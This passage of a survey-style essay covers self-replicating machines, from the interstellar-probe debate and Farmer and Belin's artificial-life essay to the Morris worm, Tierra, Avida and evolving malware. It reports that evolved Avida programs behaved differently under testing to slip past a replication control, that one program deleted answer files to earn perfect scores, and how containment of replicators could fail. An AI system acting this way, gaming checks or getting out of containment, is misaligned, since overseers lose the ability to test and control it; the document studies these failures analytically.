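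Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, wrote to *Physics Today* that he found an even smaller chance plausible. He noted how hard it is to get people to spend 30 billion dollars on research that produces results in 10 or 20 years. If the results took 10,000 years, he thought, the chance of a species sending probes might be below one in ten billion. Every habitable planet could then have an intelligent species without any of them having sent a probe. His argument depended on the cost and the long wait, however, and a rich enough civilisation might consider the probes a minor expense.

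The calculation also assumes that civilisations decide independently. If the danger is obvious to anyone clever enough to build the machines, they may all refrain for the same reason, and their number then adds little to the risk. This is the best defence of Sagan and Newman, but human history counts against it. People built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while knowing what they could do. Ellery, who works on 3D-printing electric motors from materials like those found on the Moon, argues that humans are already developing self-replicating machines and that other technological species would do the same. We cannot be sure from one species what all the others would do, but humans are the only technological species we can observe.

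A physical obstacle would stop everyone more reliably than prudence would. Drake (1985) considered whether interstellar space contains particles about a centimetre across, which would be deadly to a ship moving at a few per cent of the speed of light, but found no support for this in studies of meteors. He also described a model by Newman and Sagan in which colonies spread slowly through the Galaxy, like a diffusing gas. Ellery objects that colonisation models do not apply to self-replicating probes, whose purpose is to explore every system.

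Civilisations might also stop one another's probes. According to Tipler's letter to The New York Review of Books, Sagan thought that an advanced civilisation would prevent intelligent machines from spreading through the Galaxy. This would require only one prudent civilisation, if it were strong enough. But pursuers no faster than the probes would never catch the leading ones, so they would have to be waiting at the stars ahead. They would then need to be almost everywhere, probably including our solar system, and it would be hard to supply that many without self-replication.

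Benford's proposal in *Physics Today* requires less restraint. He thought wise civilisations might build the probes but keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home. Three hundred parsecs is about 1,000 light years, and the Galaxy's disc has room for roughly 2,500 territories of that radius. If he was right, the absence of probes here shows only that no such civilisation lives within about 1,000 light years of us. But the limit has to hold in every copy, so the proposal again depends on whether designers can make a restriction permanent.

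### Probes that kill

David Brin, a physicist and novelist, considered a darker explanation in his 1983 paper "The Great Silence". Self-replicating probes might home in on radio signals and destroy whoever sent them. The Galaxy would then be quiet because civilisations died soon after they discovered radio. Brin's hypothesis has an advantage over Sagan and Newman's, because only one civilisation would have to release such probes, on purpose or through a malfunction, to silence all the others.

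Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives a reason someone might do it on purpose. Two civilisations that meet once and know nothing of each other's intentions are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. He calls the result a "Berserker strategy", after the killing machines of science fiction. But the conclusion depends on the payoffs. Leaving the other side alone may be better if an attack is likely to fail or reveals the attacker's position to a third civilisation.

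Humans have been sending out radio signals for about a century and are still here, which is evidence against a killer probe in our solar system, unless it responds only to a stronger signal. It is much weaker evidence against one at another star. A probe ten light years away, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would detect our signals after ten years and need another hundred to arrive.

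### What the silence can show

Tipler's last premise, that no probe is here, is less secure than he made it sound. A single probe working as designed could be very hard to find. Orbiting cameras have mapped the Moon at half a metre per pixel, and telescopes have searched some of the stable points near the Earth and Moon without success. But Ellery estimates that finding human-sized objects on the 10,000 or so candidate asteroids would take images of 10 centimetres per pixel. In 2022 he thought that a self-replicating machine would be too large to hide easily. In his 2025 paper, however, he judges that traces of its mining on asteroids could be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon for the unusual isotope ratios that a nuclear reactor would leave.

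Runaway probes would have taken the asteroids apart, so they would be much easier to notice than careful ones, and the state of our solar system is better evidence about them. Freitas made a similar point in a 1983 paper quoted by Centauri Dreams, arguing that the observations could at best exclude civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology and left room for millions of quieter ones.

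Even here the evidence has a serious bias, because nobody would be here to notice if runaway probes had consumed the solar system a billion years ago. Suppose that such probes had destroyed nine out of ten planetary systems before intelligent life could appear in them. Observers in the remaining systems would still find their own system intact, so an untouched solar system cannot show that runaway growth is rare. An untouched Galaxy is not much better evidence, because a partly consumed one would probably not stay that way for more than a billion years.

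This bias has less effect on evidence from other galaxies, because we could exist whatever had happened there. Machines that used most of a galaxy's starlight should give off that energy as infrared heat, and Ellery reports that searches have found no galaxy with this signature. According to Universe Today, the astronomer David Kipping has extended Tipler's reasoning to probes that spread between galaxies.

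The dispute doesn't establish how dangerous a replicator built by humans would be. If Tipler was right, no one else has ever had the chance to build one, and if Sagan and Newman were right, everyone who had the chance chose not to. In both cases nobody has tried, so we can't infer from the absence of alien probes how often such machines get out of control.

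## The artificial-life argument of Farmer and Belin (1987–1992)

In the late 1980s, a group of scientists came to self-replicating machines through biology rather than astronomy. They hoped to learn whether life needs carbon chemistry by making life without it. One of them, the physicist Doyne Farmer, wrote the essay *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* with the lawyer Alletta Belin (Farmer and Belin, 1990). They predicted that within 50 to 100 years, organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve into something their designers had not intended. They thought the outcome could range from a disaster to a successor that humanity might be proud of.

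### Langton's workshop

In September 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton brought 160 people to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico for the first workshop on artificial life. In his account of the meeting, he wrote that the new field rested on the idea that life is a property of the way matter is organised, not of the matter itself. On this view, if the molecules of a living thing were replaced with other parts that interacted in the same way, the result would be just as alive. A computer program could therefore be alive instead of only imitating life.

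Langton thought this gave researchers a heavy responsibility. He wrote that humans had acquired the power to extinguish life on Earth by the middle of the twentieth century and would be able to create life by the end of it. They could not foresee all the effects, because even very simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody can predict. Scientists had also designed the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, and *Artificial Life* (Levy, 1992) described how this history and the story of Frankenstein weighed on the participants. According to *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (Yaeger, 1990), Langton said at the second conference, in February 1990, that he had planned the workshop as a contrast with the bomb project, open to everyone, attentive to consequences and without a military aim. Attendance had by then grown to about 340 scientists.

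From the start, the field lacked a system that could evolve anything wholly new. Larry Yaeger, who filmed the 1987 talks for Apple, noticed that in the evolving systems on show, the programmer had always decided in advance which genes could exist and what each one did, so evolution could only shuffle them. In *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987), he reported that participants saw the need for an open-ended system but that nobody could suggest how to build one.

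### From computer viruses to artificial life

Farmer and Belin wrote their essay for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where science would lead in 50 to 100 years. They then published it in the proceedings of the second artificial-life conference (Farmer and Belin, 1991).

Farmer and Belin began by asking what would count as life. No single property seemed to define it, so they listed eight. A living thing is a pattern rather than a particular piece of material, since our bodies replace most of their cells many times. It reproduces, or has relatives that do (mules are alive but sterile). It stores a description of itself, turns matter and energy from its surroundings into its own structure, and responds to changes around it. Its parts depend on one another, so cutting it in two often kills it. It survives small disturbances, and its lineage can evolve.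 They treated life as a matter of degree, so something with most of these properties could be partly alive.

Computer viruses were their main example. In 1988 a self-copying program brought computers at many American universities and laboratories to a standstill. A virus is a pattern on a disk that stores its own description and copies itself to other disks. It uses the computer's power and processor much as a biological virus uses a cell's metabolism, and erasing a few of its instructions kills it. But viruses did not clearly have the last two properties. A random change to a virus's instructions almost always breaks it, so viruses had developed mainly because programmers rewrote them.

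Farmer and Belin admitted that most self-copying patterns in their own field were just as fragile. In the Game of Life, where squares on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule, a small change usually destroys a pattern that can copy itself. But Langton had found sturdier patterns on other grids, and the physicist Steen Rasmussen had built a computer world called VENUS in which simple self-copying programs arose from partly random instructions. None of these had evolved beyond a fairly simple level. Farmer and Belin thought the central problem of the field was probably how to make such patterns robust enough to keep growing more complex. Tierra, a computer world in which self-copying programs evolved parasites, soon made the problem look less hopeless.

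The computer viruses of 1990 broke too easily to show the danger of evolutionary escape, though they could show the danger of runaway growth. Farmer and Belin expected that someone would eventually write a virus that could evolve far beyond its original form. They also said that all responsible researchers kept their digital organisms in special environments where they could not reach the computer's operating system. This containment did not stop pranksters from writing viruses.

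### Why people would build it anyway

Farmer and Belin thought artificial life would come whether or not anyone studied it, because it would be profitable. They expected it to arrive gradually, through many small improvements to useful tools. They pointed to the Macintosh computer, which Apple already made in factories with very little human labour, and to NASA's plan for a lunar factory, whose return on the initial investment they called almost unlimited. They reported that 100 tonnes of equipment would be enough to start the factory, but the NASA team had offered that figure only as a crude estimate.

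The profit motive gives people a reason to build machines that replicate, but not obviously machines that evolve. A mining company wants its machines to mine, and would probably regard mutations as defects. Farmer and Belin could answer that useful machines have to adapt, since they argued that software would need to learn from experience, pursue goals in unclear situations and add to itself as its needs changed. Demand for that flexibility may also give companies a reason to build machines that can evolve. But their claim that artificial life is unavoidable doesn't follow, because the incentive to build a self-replicating factory has existed for decades and nobody has built one.

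### Evolution by deliberate editing

The essay's main addition to the earlier arguments is its treatment of speed. In Darwinian evolution, new variants come from random mutation, and organisms cannot pass on what they acquire during their lives. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly believed that they could, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Farmer and Belin pointed out that culture does evolve in the way Lamarck described, because people hand on what they have learned. Humans went from early language to landing on the Moon in perhaps 50,000 years, a short time for biological evolution.

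Artificial organisms would extend this kind of inheritance to the body, because their descriptions would be computer files that someone could read and edit. In Farmer and Belin's version, the giraffe realises that a longer neck would be useful and rewrites its offspring's genes. At first people would do the editing, as they do with the blueprint of a car. Later, more intelligent machines might edit their own descriptions. Farmer and Belin expected this to speed up evolution about as much as culture had.

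They gave no figures, but an example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a million machines each make one copy a year and miscopy each symbol of the description with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A particular change to one symbol will appear about once every 10,000 years. If an improvement needs two changes at once, because either alone would stop the machine from working, the average wait is about 100 trillion years, whereas an editor who understands the design can make both changes in a day.

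An editor can also make bigger improvements, and machines with these take over much sooner. Suppose that one machine in a million belongs to a kind that doubles in number every 11 months, while the rest take a year. If crowding affects both kinds equally, the faster kind will be as numerous as the rest after about 220 years. If the faster kind doubles every six months instead, this takes 20 years.

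Machines that copy themselves perfectly could still evolve if someone kept editing their descriptions. Accurate copying is therefore less of a safeguard than it seemed in the dispute over interstellar probes.

However, the speed-up depends on understanding the design. Farmer and Belin expected that reading and altering genes would soon be easy, but that predicting the effect of a change would be hard because genes depend on one another. The parts of a complicated machine also depend on one another. An editor who can't predict the effect of a change has to build and test each variant, which takes time and material. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin report that by 2020 researchers had done little work on Lamarckian inheritance in machines, and that some doubted its reliability when a machine copies itself by inspecting its own body. Taylor and Dorin knew of no serious scientific study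 of machines that design better successors.

Fast evolution also need not lead to escape, because an editor, unlike natural selection, can favour designs other than those that spread best. The owner of some mining machines could redesign them every month and still keep them obedient. They would escape only if an editor made them spread, deliberately or by mistake, and nobody removed them in time. Escape is more likely with many competing owners, because the designs that spread best will come to outnumber the others, whatever their editors intended.

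### Weapons

Farmer and Belin were most frightened by the use of self-reproducing machines in war. They took their example from *Fiasco*, a 1986 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. As they retell it, explorers reach a planet with what looks like a ring of Saturn's kind but is made of attack satellites and anti-missile weapons. The ring began as a shield against nuclear missiles, like the one the United States was planning in the 1980s. Each side learned to jam the other's equipment, so both gave their satellites more independence. They also made the satellites self-reproducing because lifting material into space was hard. The ring evolved into an ecology of hostile machines that nobody on the planet could control. Farmer and Belin found this "all too believable".

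The novel contains a reason for losing control that the mining example lacks, although fiction isn't evidence. A mining company would have good reason to keep both controls on a lunar factory, the radio switch and the need for imported parts. In a war, the enemy could use the switch and shoot down the supply ships, so each side would want weapons that needed neither.

Farmer and Belin compared self-reproducing weapons with nuclear weapons, which governments find very hard to agree to dismantle. Agreement might not be enough to eliminate self-reproducing ones, because they could replace their losses faster than people destroyed them. Farmer and Belin hoped that treaties would suppress military uses of artificial life before anyone developed them. They also wrote that a war between artificial armies would "certainly" destroy the countries that fought it and might leave behind machines even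 more hostile than their makers. "Certainly" is too strong, because weapons that needed chips or fuel from home would run down once the war had ruined the industries that supplied them. Only weapons with complete closure could survive their makers for long.

### How far into space

Farmer and Belin thought outer space suits machines better than people, because machines need no oxygen or water, can run on sunlight, and can travel on solar sails. They wrote that if people ever want to explore the solar system and use its resources, self-reproducing machines are the natural way to do it.

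They went no further than that. Their abstract describes the worst outcome as a "terrestrial disaster". The only hint of anything larger is a remark that the change to Lamarckian evolution would be a landmark in the history of the Earth, "and possibly the entire universe". They did not discuss starships, estimate how far machines might spread, or cite the dispute over interstellar probes. The idea that evolving machines might overrun the Galaxy comes from joining their argument to Tipler's case for probes and to the fears of Sagan and Newman. The joined argument goes roughly like this:

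1. People will build self-replicating machines and use them in space, because it pays.
2. People or the machines themselves will edit the designs, so the machines will evolve quickly.
3. Some variants will spread better than the original and escape human control.
4. Some of these will be able to make all their own parts away from Earth.
5. Some will cross interstellar space and replicate again when they arrive.
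6. Nobody will stop them, and they will destroy something more valuable than themselves.

Farmer and Belin argued for the first two premises and, in the case of weapons, for the third. Tipler argued that machines could make all their own parts and cross interstellar space, but he meant probes built for that purpose. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only about a 26% chance of being true.

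The evolution that lets machines escape human control could also make them less likely to leave for the stars. Selection in the solar system favours machines that turn nearby material into copies fastest. On Tipler's figures, launching one probe uses enough material to make about 10,000 more machines of the same size. While nearby material lasts, machines that launch probes will leave fewer descendants at home than machines that don't. When it runs out, leaving becomes an advantage, but by then the machines may have lost the ability to build starships.

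An intelligent machine could get round this by planning ahead. It could design a starship even if none of its ancestors had built one, as people designed Moon rockets. The combined argument therefore requires either machines that can plan and redesign themselves or probes built for interstellar travel from the start. Ordinary mining machines that mutated would probably stay in the solar system.

### A worthy successor

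Farmer and Belin thought the replacement of humans by machines need not be a disaster. They wrote that no species lasts forever and that we have no reason to think we are an exception. Humans may be the first species to create their own successors, which could be cold and malevolent or far wiser than we are. They thought that rejecting artificial life without deeper thought was a sign of "shallow anthropocentrism". They compared the best outcome to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which children develop telepathy and become so advanced that their parents can only watch with pride and sadness.

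Farmer and Belin thought people could influence what kind of successors they got, because people would choose the form and drives of the first artificial organisms. War machines would probably have hostile descendants, and productive tools would probably have better ones. But this is hard to reconcile with very fast evolution, because the faster the organisms change, the less their original design may matter after a few hundred generations.

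One possible answer is that a machine editing its offspring would try to give them its own aims, so deliberate evolution might preserve the original drives better than natural evolution, which relies on random mutation. This works only if the machine can predict the effects of its edits, and only while it isn't being outcompeted by rivals with a stronger drive to spread. Farmer and Belin also suggested that great intelligence might lead to enlightened behaviour, but they gave no argument for this.

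### The predictions so far

Farmer and Belin thought scientists might be able to read the whole human genome by 2000. In June of that year two teams announced a rough draft, and an international project finished most of the remaining work in 2003.

Farmer and Belin estimated that the brain has 10 billion neurons, each handling about 100 bits a second, for a total of 10¹² bits a second. Computers had become about 1,000 times more powerful every twenty years, which means doubling every two years. At that rate they would match the brain by about 2025, and even an error of a factor of 1,000 would move the date by only twenty years. On this measure the hardware came early, since the fastest supercomputer had passed 10¹² arithmetic operations a second by 1997 and graphics cards for home computers did so in 2008. By 2022 the fastest supercomputer could perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, a million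 times their estimate for the brain.

This kind of estimate may not measure the right thing. At the 1990 conference, one speaker quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that a gram of brain is equivalent to about a billion computer instructions a second. Yaeger records that Maureen Gremillion, who modelled the human visual cortex at Los Alamos, told the speaker that Moravec's theories were completely wrong.

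Farmer and Belin expected software to take longer than hardware, and thought artificial life would fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century if it needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs. Part of this forecast has been confirmed, since programs that learn, pursue goals and write other programs are now in everyday use. They did not have to reproduce to become useful, because people copy them. As far as anyone knows, none of them forms a population that survives and evolves without human help, as artificial life in Farmer and Belin's full sense would.

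Langton predicted that humans would be able to create life by 2000, but this did not happen in any sense that biologists generally accept. At the 1990 conference, he expected humans and artificial life to develop together for the next 100 to 1,000 years before other forms of life took over. Farmer remarked there that evolution seems to accelerate constantly, and Yaeger wondered whether it might eventually level off.

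### Moravec, Hayles and the evolutionary story

Moravec was more certain than Farmer and Belin that machines would replace humans. In his talk at the 1987 workshop, he called human culture a "genetic takeover" already under way and expected computers to reach human intelligence in 20 to 50 years, or between 2007 and 2037. He developed the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). According to Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, he drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began as self-copying silicon crystals, which carbon-based replicators later displaced. In Moravec's version, silicon then displaces carbon-based life in the form of computers. Hayles notes that the crystal theory has lost most of its support.

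In Moravec's takeover, machines replace people because they are more capable, and people build them for that reason. This doesn't require runaway growth or machines evolving out of human control. Moravec also hoped to preserve human consciousness by transferring it into computers, so some of our successors might be former humans.

Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, thinks the field's evolutionary story assumes much of its own conclusion. Langton first separates an organism's logical form from its material and then defines life as a property of the form, so computer programs count as alive by definition. Researchers then describe the programs as ancestors and parasites struggling to survive, although Tierra actually displays bar graphs of programs of different lengths. Finally, some researchers describe both humans and machines as processors of information. If processing information is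 all that matters, faster machines are bound to replace us, and we can only fight them or join them. Hayles rejects that premise. She argues that humans are bodies in a physical world and that a simulation leaves out much of what that involves.

Farmer and Belin's argument survives part of this criticism. A computer virus that wipes a disk does the same damage whether or not anyone calls it alive. Evolution requires only that copies inherit differences that affect how well they spread. Machines could also harm people without competing with them at processing information, just as humans have driven many species to extinction because they wanted the land.

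The point about bodies is harder to answer. In *Artificial Life* (Langton, 1989), the proceedings of the first workshop, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee warned that researchers would have to distinguish simulations of life from realizations of it. Farmer and Belin moved from computer viruses to lunar miners but said little about how they differ. Their list of eight properties obscures the difference, because a virus can satisfy it by using its host's metabolism, while a lunar miner has to build its own out of rock.

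## Programs that copy themselves and evolve: what the experiments showed (1988–2026)

Farmer and Belin expected that someone would eventually write a computer virus able to evolve. Nobody can test how self-copying lunar factories would evolve, but researchers have bred self-copying programs since about 1990, and a program can go through thousands of generations in a few days. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether copying errors can cause machines to escape human control. The best-known case of a self-copying program getting out of control did not involve evolution.

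### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It exploited flaws in common network software and guessed passwords. Within about a day it had reached perhaps 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, describes it as one of the first internet worms to cause widespread damage.

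The worm deleted nothing, but it brought machines to a halt by running too many copies of itself on each one. Morris had tried to prevent this by making each new copy check whether another was already running, in which case one of the two would stop. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking a reply to this check, so Morris made about one copy in seven keep running regardless. On a machine that the worm entered 70 times, about ten copies would have become permanent, each looking for new machines.

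A badly chosen number in a working design caused this runaway growth. It ended within days because all the copies broke in by the same few routes. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and published fixes that stopped every copy. If the copies had varied in how they broke in, some might have kept running despite those fixes.

In his 1994 article "Computer Viruses as Artificial Life", Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had analysed the worm, found that viruses came close to meeting the usual lists of properties of living things. He attributed this to flaws in the lists and did not accept that viruses were alive. He also opposed releasing viruses to study them, because the experiment would take place on other people's computers.

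### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to create programs that could evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) wrote that computer viruses and worms could copy themselves but would probably never evolve. He thought the same of the programs in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Evolution was unlikely because almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program from working.

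Ray therefore designed an imaginary computer, called Tierra, with a language in which random changes were less likely to break a program. It had only 32 instructions, while Core War's language has about 10¹¹ if instructions containing different numbers are counted separately. He then wrote one program by hand, the "ancestor", which was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. It calculated its length by finding its beginning and end, requested a free block of memory of that size, and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own processor and did the same.

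Memory was scarce in Tierra, which had room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 copies of the ancestor program. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs and those that had made the most errors. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper the creatures would live forever and leave no room for new ones. The programs also competed for processor time, which Tierra shared out in short turns.

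According to Hayles, Tierra flipped one random bit for every 10,000 instructions executed and miscopied one in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The miscopying left errors in 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring. That proportion would be unacceptable in a factory, but it is well below the error threshold for a program that multiplies twice as fast as its variants.

Ray left Tierra running overnight and thought he would be lucky to find a program one or two instructions different from the ancestor. In the morning he found a community of programs, including one only 22 instructions long. A program that short can reproduce between three and four times as fast as the ancestor if copying takes up most of its time.

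Other programs had become parasites, through a peculiarity of Tierra's language. In most machine code, a jump instruction gives a numerical address, but in Tierra it gives a short pattern, and the system searches nearby memory for the opposite pattern, with every 0 and 1 exchanged. For example, a program might jump from its first part to its second by giving the pattern 1100, which leads it to 0011. If a mutation changes 1100 to 1110, the program jumps to the nearest 0001 instead, which may be inside a neighbour. Programs could not write in a neighbour's memory, but they could run its code, so a program could lose its own copying instructions and still reproduce by using a neighbour's.

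One such parasite had 45 instructions. In later runs Ray found "hyperparasites". When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying code, the code used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyperparasite instead of returning control to the parasite.

Tierra shows that inherited errors can quickly produce variants that spread better than the original design, which is the core of evolutionary escape. Much of the improvement came from selection removing instructions that a program did not need for copying itself, and selection would probably remove a built-in limit on copying in the same way. If Ray had given the ancestor a counter that ended replication after ten generations, as the NASA team suggested for lunar factories, descendants of the first working program to lose the counter would soon have taken over the memory.

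### Why the programs stayed inside

None of Ray's programs could leave Tierra. They ran on a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software on a real one. A real processor has no instruction for jumping to the opposite of a pattern, so it would treat a Tierran program as meaningless data. Ray wrote that the programs were no more of a threat than a word processor's text file. He used a virtual machine partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses whose changing code made them hard to eradicate. He also suspected that real machine code was too brittle for much evolution, which would make the precaution unnecessary.

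The virtual machine confined the programs because their language had no instruction for opening a file or sending a message. Mutation therefore couldn't produce either ability, which left selection nothing to improve. Containment could still fail if some sequence of instructions triggered a bug in the simulator, or if the simulator's owner added new instructions to the language.

Ray soon planned to do the second of these. At a conference in 1994, according to Hayles, he suggested releasing Tierra on the internet so that it could breed programs on computers all over the world. Under the plan he set out in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), volunteers would run Tierra in the background on thousands of machines, and new instructions would let the programs send messages and copies of themselves from one machine to another. Ray thought the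 programs might evolve to migrate around the planet, staying on the night side, where most owners would be asleep and plenty of processor time would be free.

He proposed this because evolution on a single machine had stopped producing anything complicated. Simple programs of 20 to 60 bytes copied themselves so quickly that larger ones could not compete. He hoped that a large, changing network would favour more elaborate behaviour and set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the main groups of animals appeared.

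The safety argument was much the same as before. The programs would move only among copies of Tierra that volunteers had installed, which would form a separate network within the internet. Ray also wanted people to search the reserve for useful programs and sell them. He thought sellers would probably first have to remove the programs' ability to copy themselves and switch off mutation. He suggested that they might then translate the programs into real machine code to make them run faster. Without the virtual machine, safety would depend on nobody restoring the copying instructions. The NASA team had expected a black market in kits to restore sterile factories' ability to reproduce.

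In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (1996), Ray still hoped to recruit thousands of people. In 1998 he and Joseph Hart described experiments with the network version that started from a hand-written program with two kinds of "cell". Both kinds survived under natural selection, but no new kinds evolved. The programs did not escape, but they had not become complex enough to seriously test the containment.

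### Playing dead in Avida

Avida, a later system similar to Tierra, gives each program private memory and rewards it with extra processor time for solving small computing tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once tried to stop its programs from evolving to replicate faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and faster replication would have confused the results. He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. For a while replication rates stayed constant, as he expected, but then they began to rise.

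He discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly once they returned to the main population. This required no intention to deceive, because a few of the many mutants happened to replicate badly on the test inputs and well elsewhere, and the test deleted competitors that replicated well in both environments.

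Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This slowed the rise but didn't end it, because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards often replicated faster.

Repeating the test would not have solved the problem completely. An organism that performs the task half the time has only about one chance in a thousand of getting through ten independent tests without performing it, but one that performs it a tenth of the time has a 35% chance. Repetition therefore favours organisms that perform the task rarely. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

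Evolution defeated a control on replication in this case, though the organisms never left Avida. The result counts against relying on a test before release, because a replicator that behaves differently during the test can pass it. Ofria's final method worked because he could measure every organism and delete any of them immediately. The owners of a lunar factory might manage something similar, but nobody could do it for probes orbiting other stars.

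Lehman and colleagues also describe evolving programs that affected files outside themselves. In one experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and all the others perfect scores. A Tierran program could not have done this because it had no access to files.

We can't estimate from these stories how often evolution gets round a control. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising cases and chose the best from 90 submissions, so experiments in which the controls worked were unlikely to be included.

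### Evolution that runs out

Ray's difficulty with complexity turned out to be general. *More Recent Developments* reports that artificial evolution typically begins with a burst of activity, then settles into a more or less stable state and produces no further innovations. Biologists see no such end point in nature. By 2020, when the book appeared, no artificial system had come close to nature's "open-ended" evolution, and researchers regarded achieving it as one of the field's great challenges.

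Because these systems settle down after a first burst of evolution, some kinds of escape are much less likely. Breaking out of a well-made virtual machine would probably take many steps, most of them useless until the last one was in place, and evolution that stalls is unlikely to get that far. But Ofria's organisms got round his test through small changes, each of which helped straight away. The failure of open-ended evolution is therefore good evidence that strong containment will hold, but little evidence that weak controls will.

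Nor does it apply to systems in which people supply the innovations, and computer viruses are the obvious example.

### Has malware evolved in the wild?

Viruses and other malware run on real computers and face constant selection, because antivirus programs delete the copies they recognise. If natural selection alone could produce dangerous programs, it would be likely to do so among malware.

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami looked for self-evolving malware and concluded that it "has yet to appear" (*Darwin Inside the Machines*, 2011, dating from 2008). Attackers had created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, but as far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of them. Many viruses could rewrite their own code to avoid recognition, but every copy of a virus still did the same thing, so a defence that recognised that behaviour would stop them all. Spafford's review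 had also found no virus whose behaviour had evolved.

Iliopoulos and colleagues found a few accidents that resemble the first step of evolution. Random damage to a copy of the Windows virus CIH altered a part it didn't need for copying itself. The damaged version kept spreading, and most antivirus scanners missed it. In another case, a bug in Microsoft Word damaged viruses in documents and created thousands of variants. Some could still spread because they contained instructions to continue after an error and needed only one intact command to copy themselves.

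The CIH variant meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, since it inherited a chance difference that helped it survive. But this was a single step and left the virus's behaviour unchanged. Nobody seems to have documented a computer virus that accumulated a series of useful random changes.

The most likely reason is that ordinary machine code is brittle. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates only a fraction of a percent of random changes, while artificial-life languages tolerate from several percent to tens of percent. If one change in 200 leaves a program working, its chance of surviving five changes in a row is about three in a trillion. If one change in four is harmless, the chance is about one in a thousand.

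Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. In a long laboratory experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that a computer virus could go through that many in weeks. They thought malware might be able to evolve if it varied by combining larger pieces of working code, but they had only a theoretical model and had not built an example.

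Malware has still changed enormously. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of malware development to the way one community of plants and animals replaces another on the same ground. Programmers can produce such a pattern without random mutation, by copying what works and abandoning what antivirus software catches. This is closer to the deliberate editing that Farmer and Belin described than to Darwinian evolution, and it depends on people continuing to edit.

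### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida started from a replicator that someone had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether a replicator could arise without being written. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and separated the two halves. The language had ten instructions, and a running program could overwrite both itself and its partner. The researchers did not score the programs or select the better ones.

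The researchers ran several versions of the experiment 1,000 times each and recorded how often replicators took over the soup:

| Starting strings | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random, with background mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

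If a single replicator takes over about 22% of the time, the 0.3% in the first row suggests that only one or two soups in a hundred contained a replicator at the start or soon afterwards, so most replicators must have appeared later. Since the runs without mutation did at least as well, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another. But chance may matter more than they thought. *BFF* (2026), a later paper on the same language, thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for raising "the issue of randomness being fast at solving self-replicators".

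Replicators did not appear in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and 25 bytes in a modified version. Neither version produced a replicator from random strings, even after billions of executions, though replicators often took over quickly when the researchers added one. A particular sequence of 25 bytes comes up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, so a language probably needs either very short replicators or some easier way to form longer ones.

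The researchers also arranged the strings on a grid, where each could interact only with its near neighbours. Replicators spread across the grid in a wave, in time proportional to the length of its sides, whereas in the fully mixed soup they multiplied exponentially. Travel time would slow the spread of interstellar probes in the same way.

These experiments show that replicators can arise without anyone writing them, so a ban on writing them might not prevent them in every kind of software. But the soup was unusually favourable to replicators because the computer ran random data as if it were a program and let it overwrite its neighbours. Ordinary operating systems are designed to prevent both. The replicators were also just as confined as Ray's, since they existed only inside a simulation.

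### Language models as editors

Brittleness is less of an obstacle if the changes aren't random. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve programs for the game Core War. These programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. Some overwrite cells at random to crash their opponents, some search for opponents, and some copy themselves to many places so that they are harder to stop.

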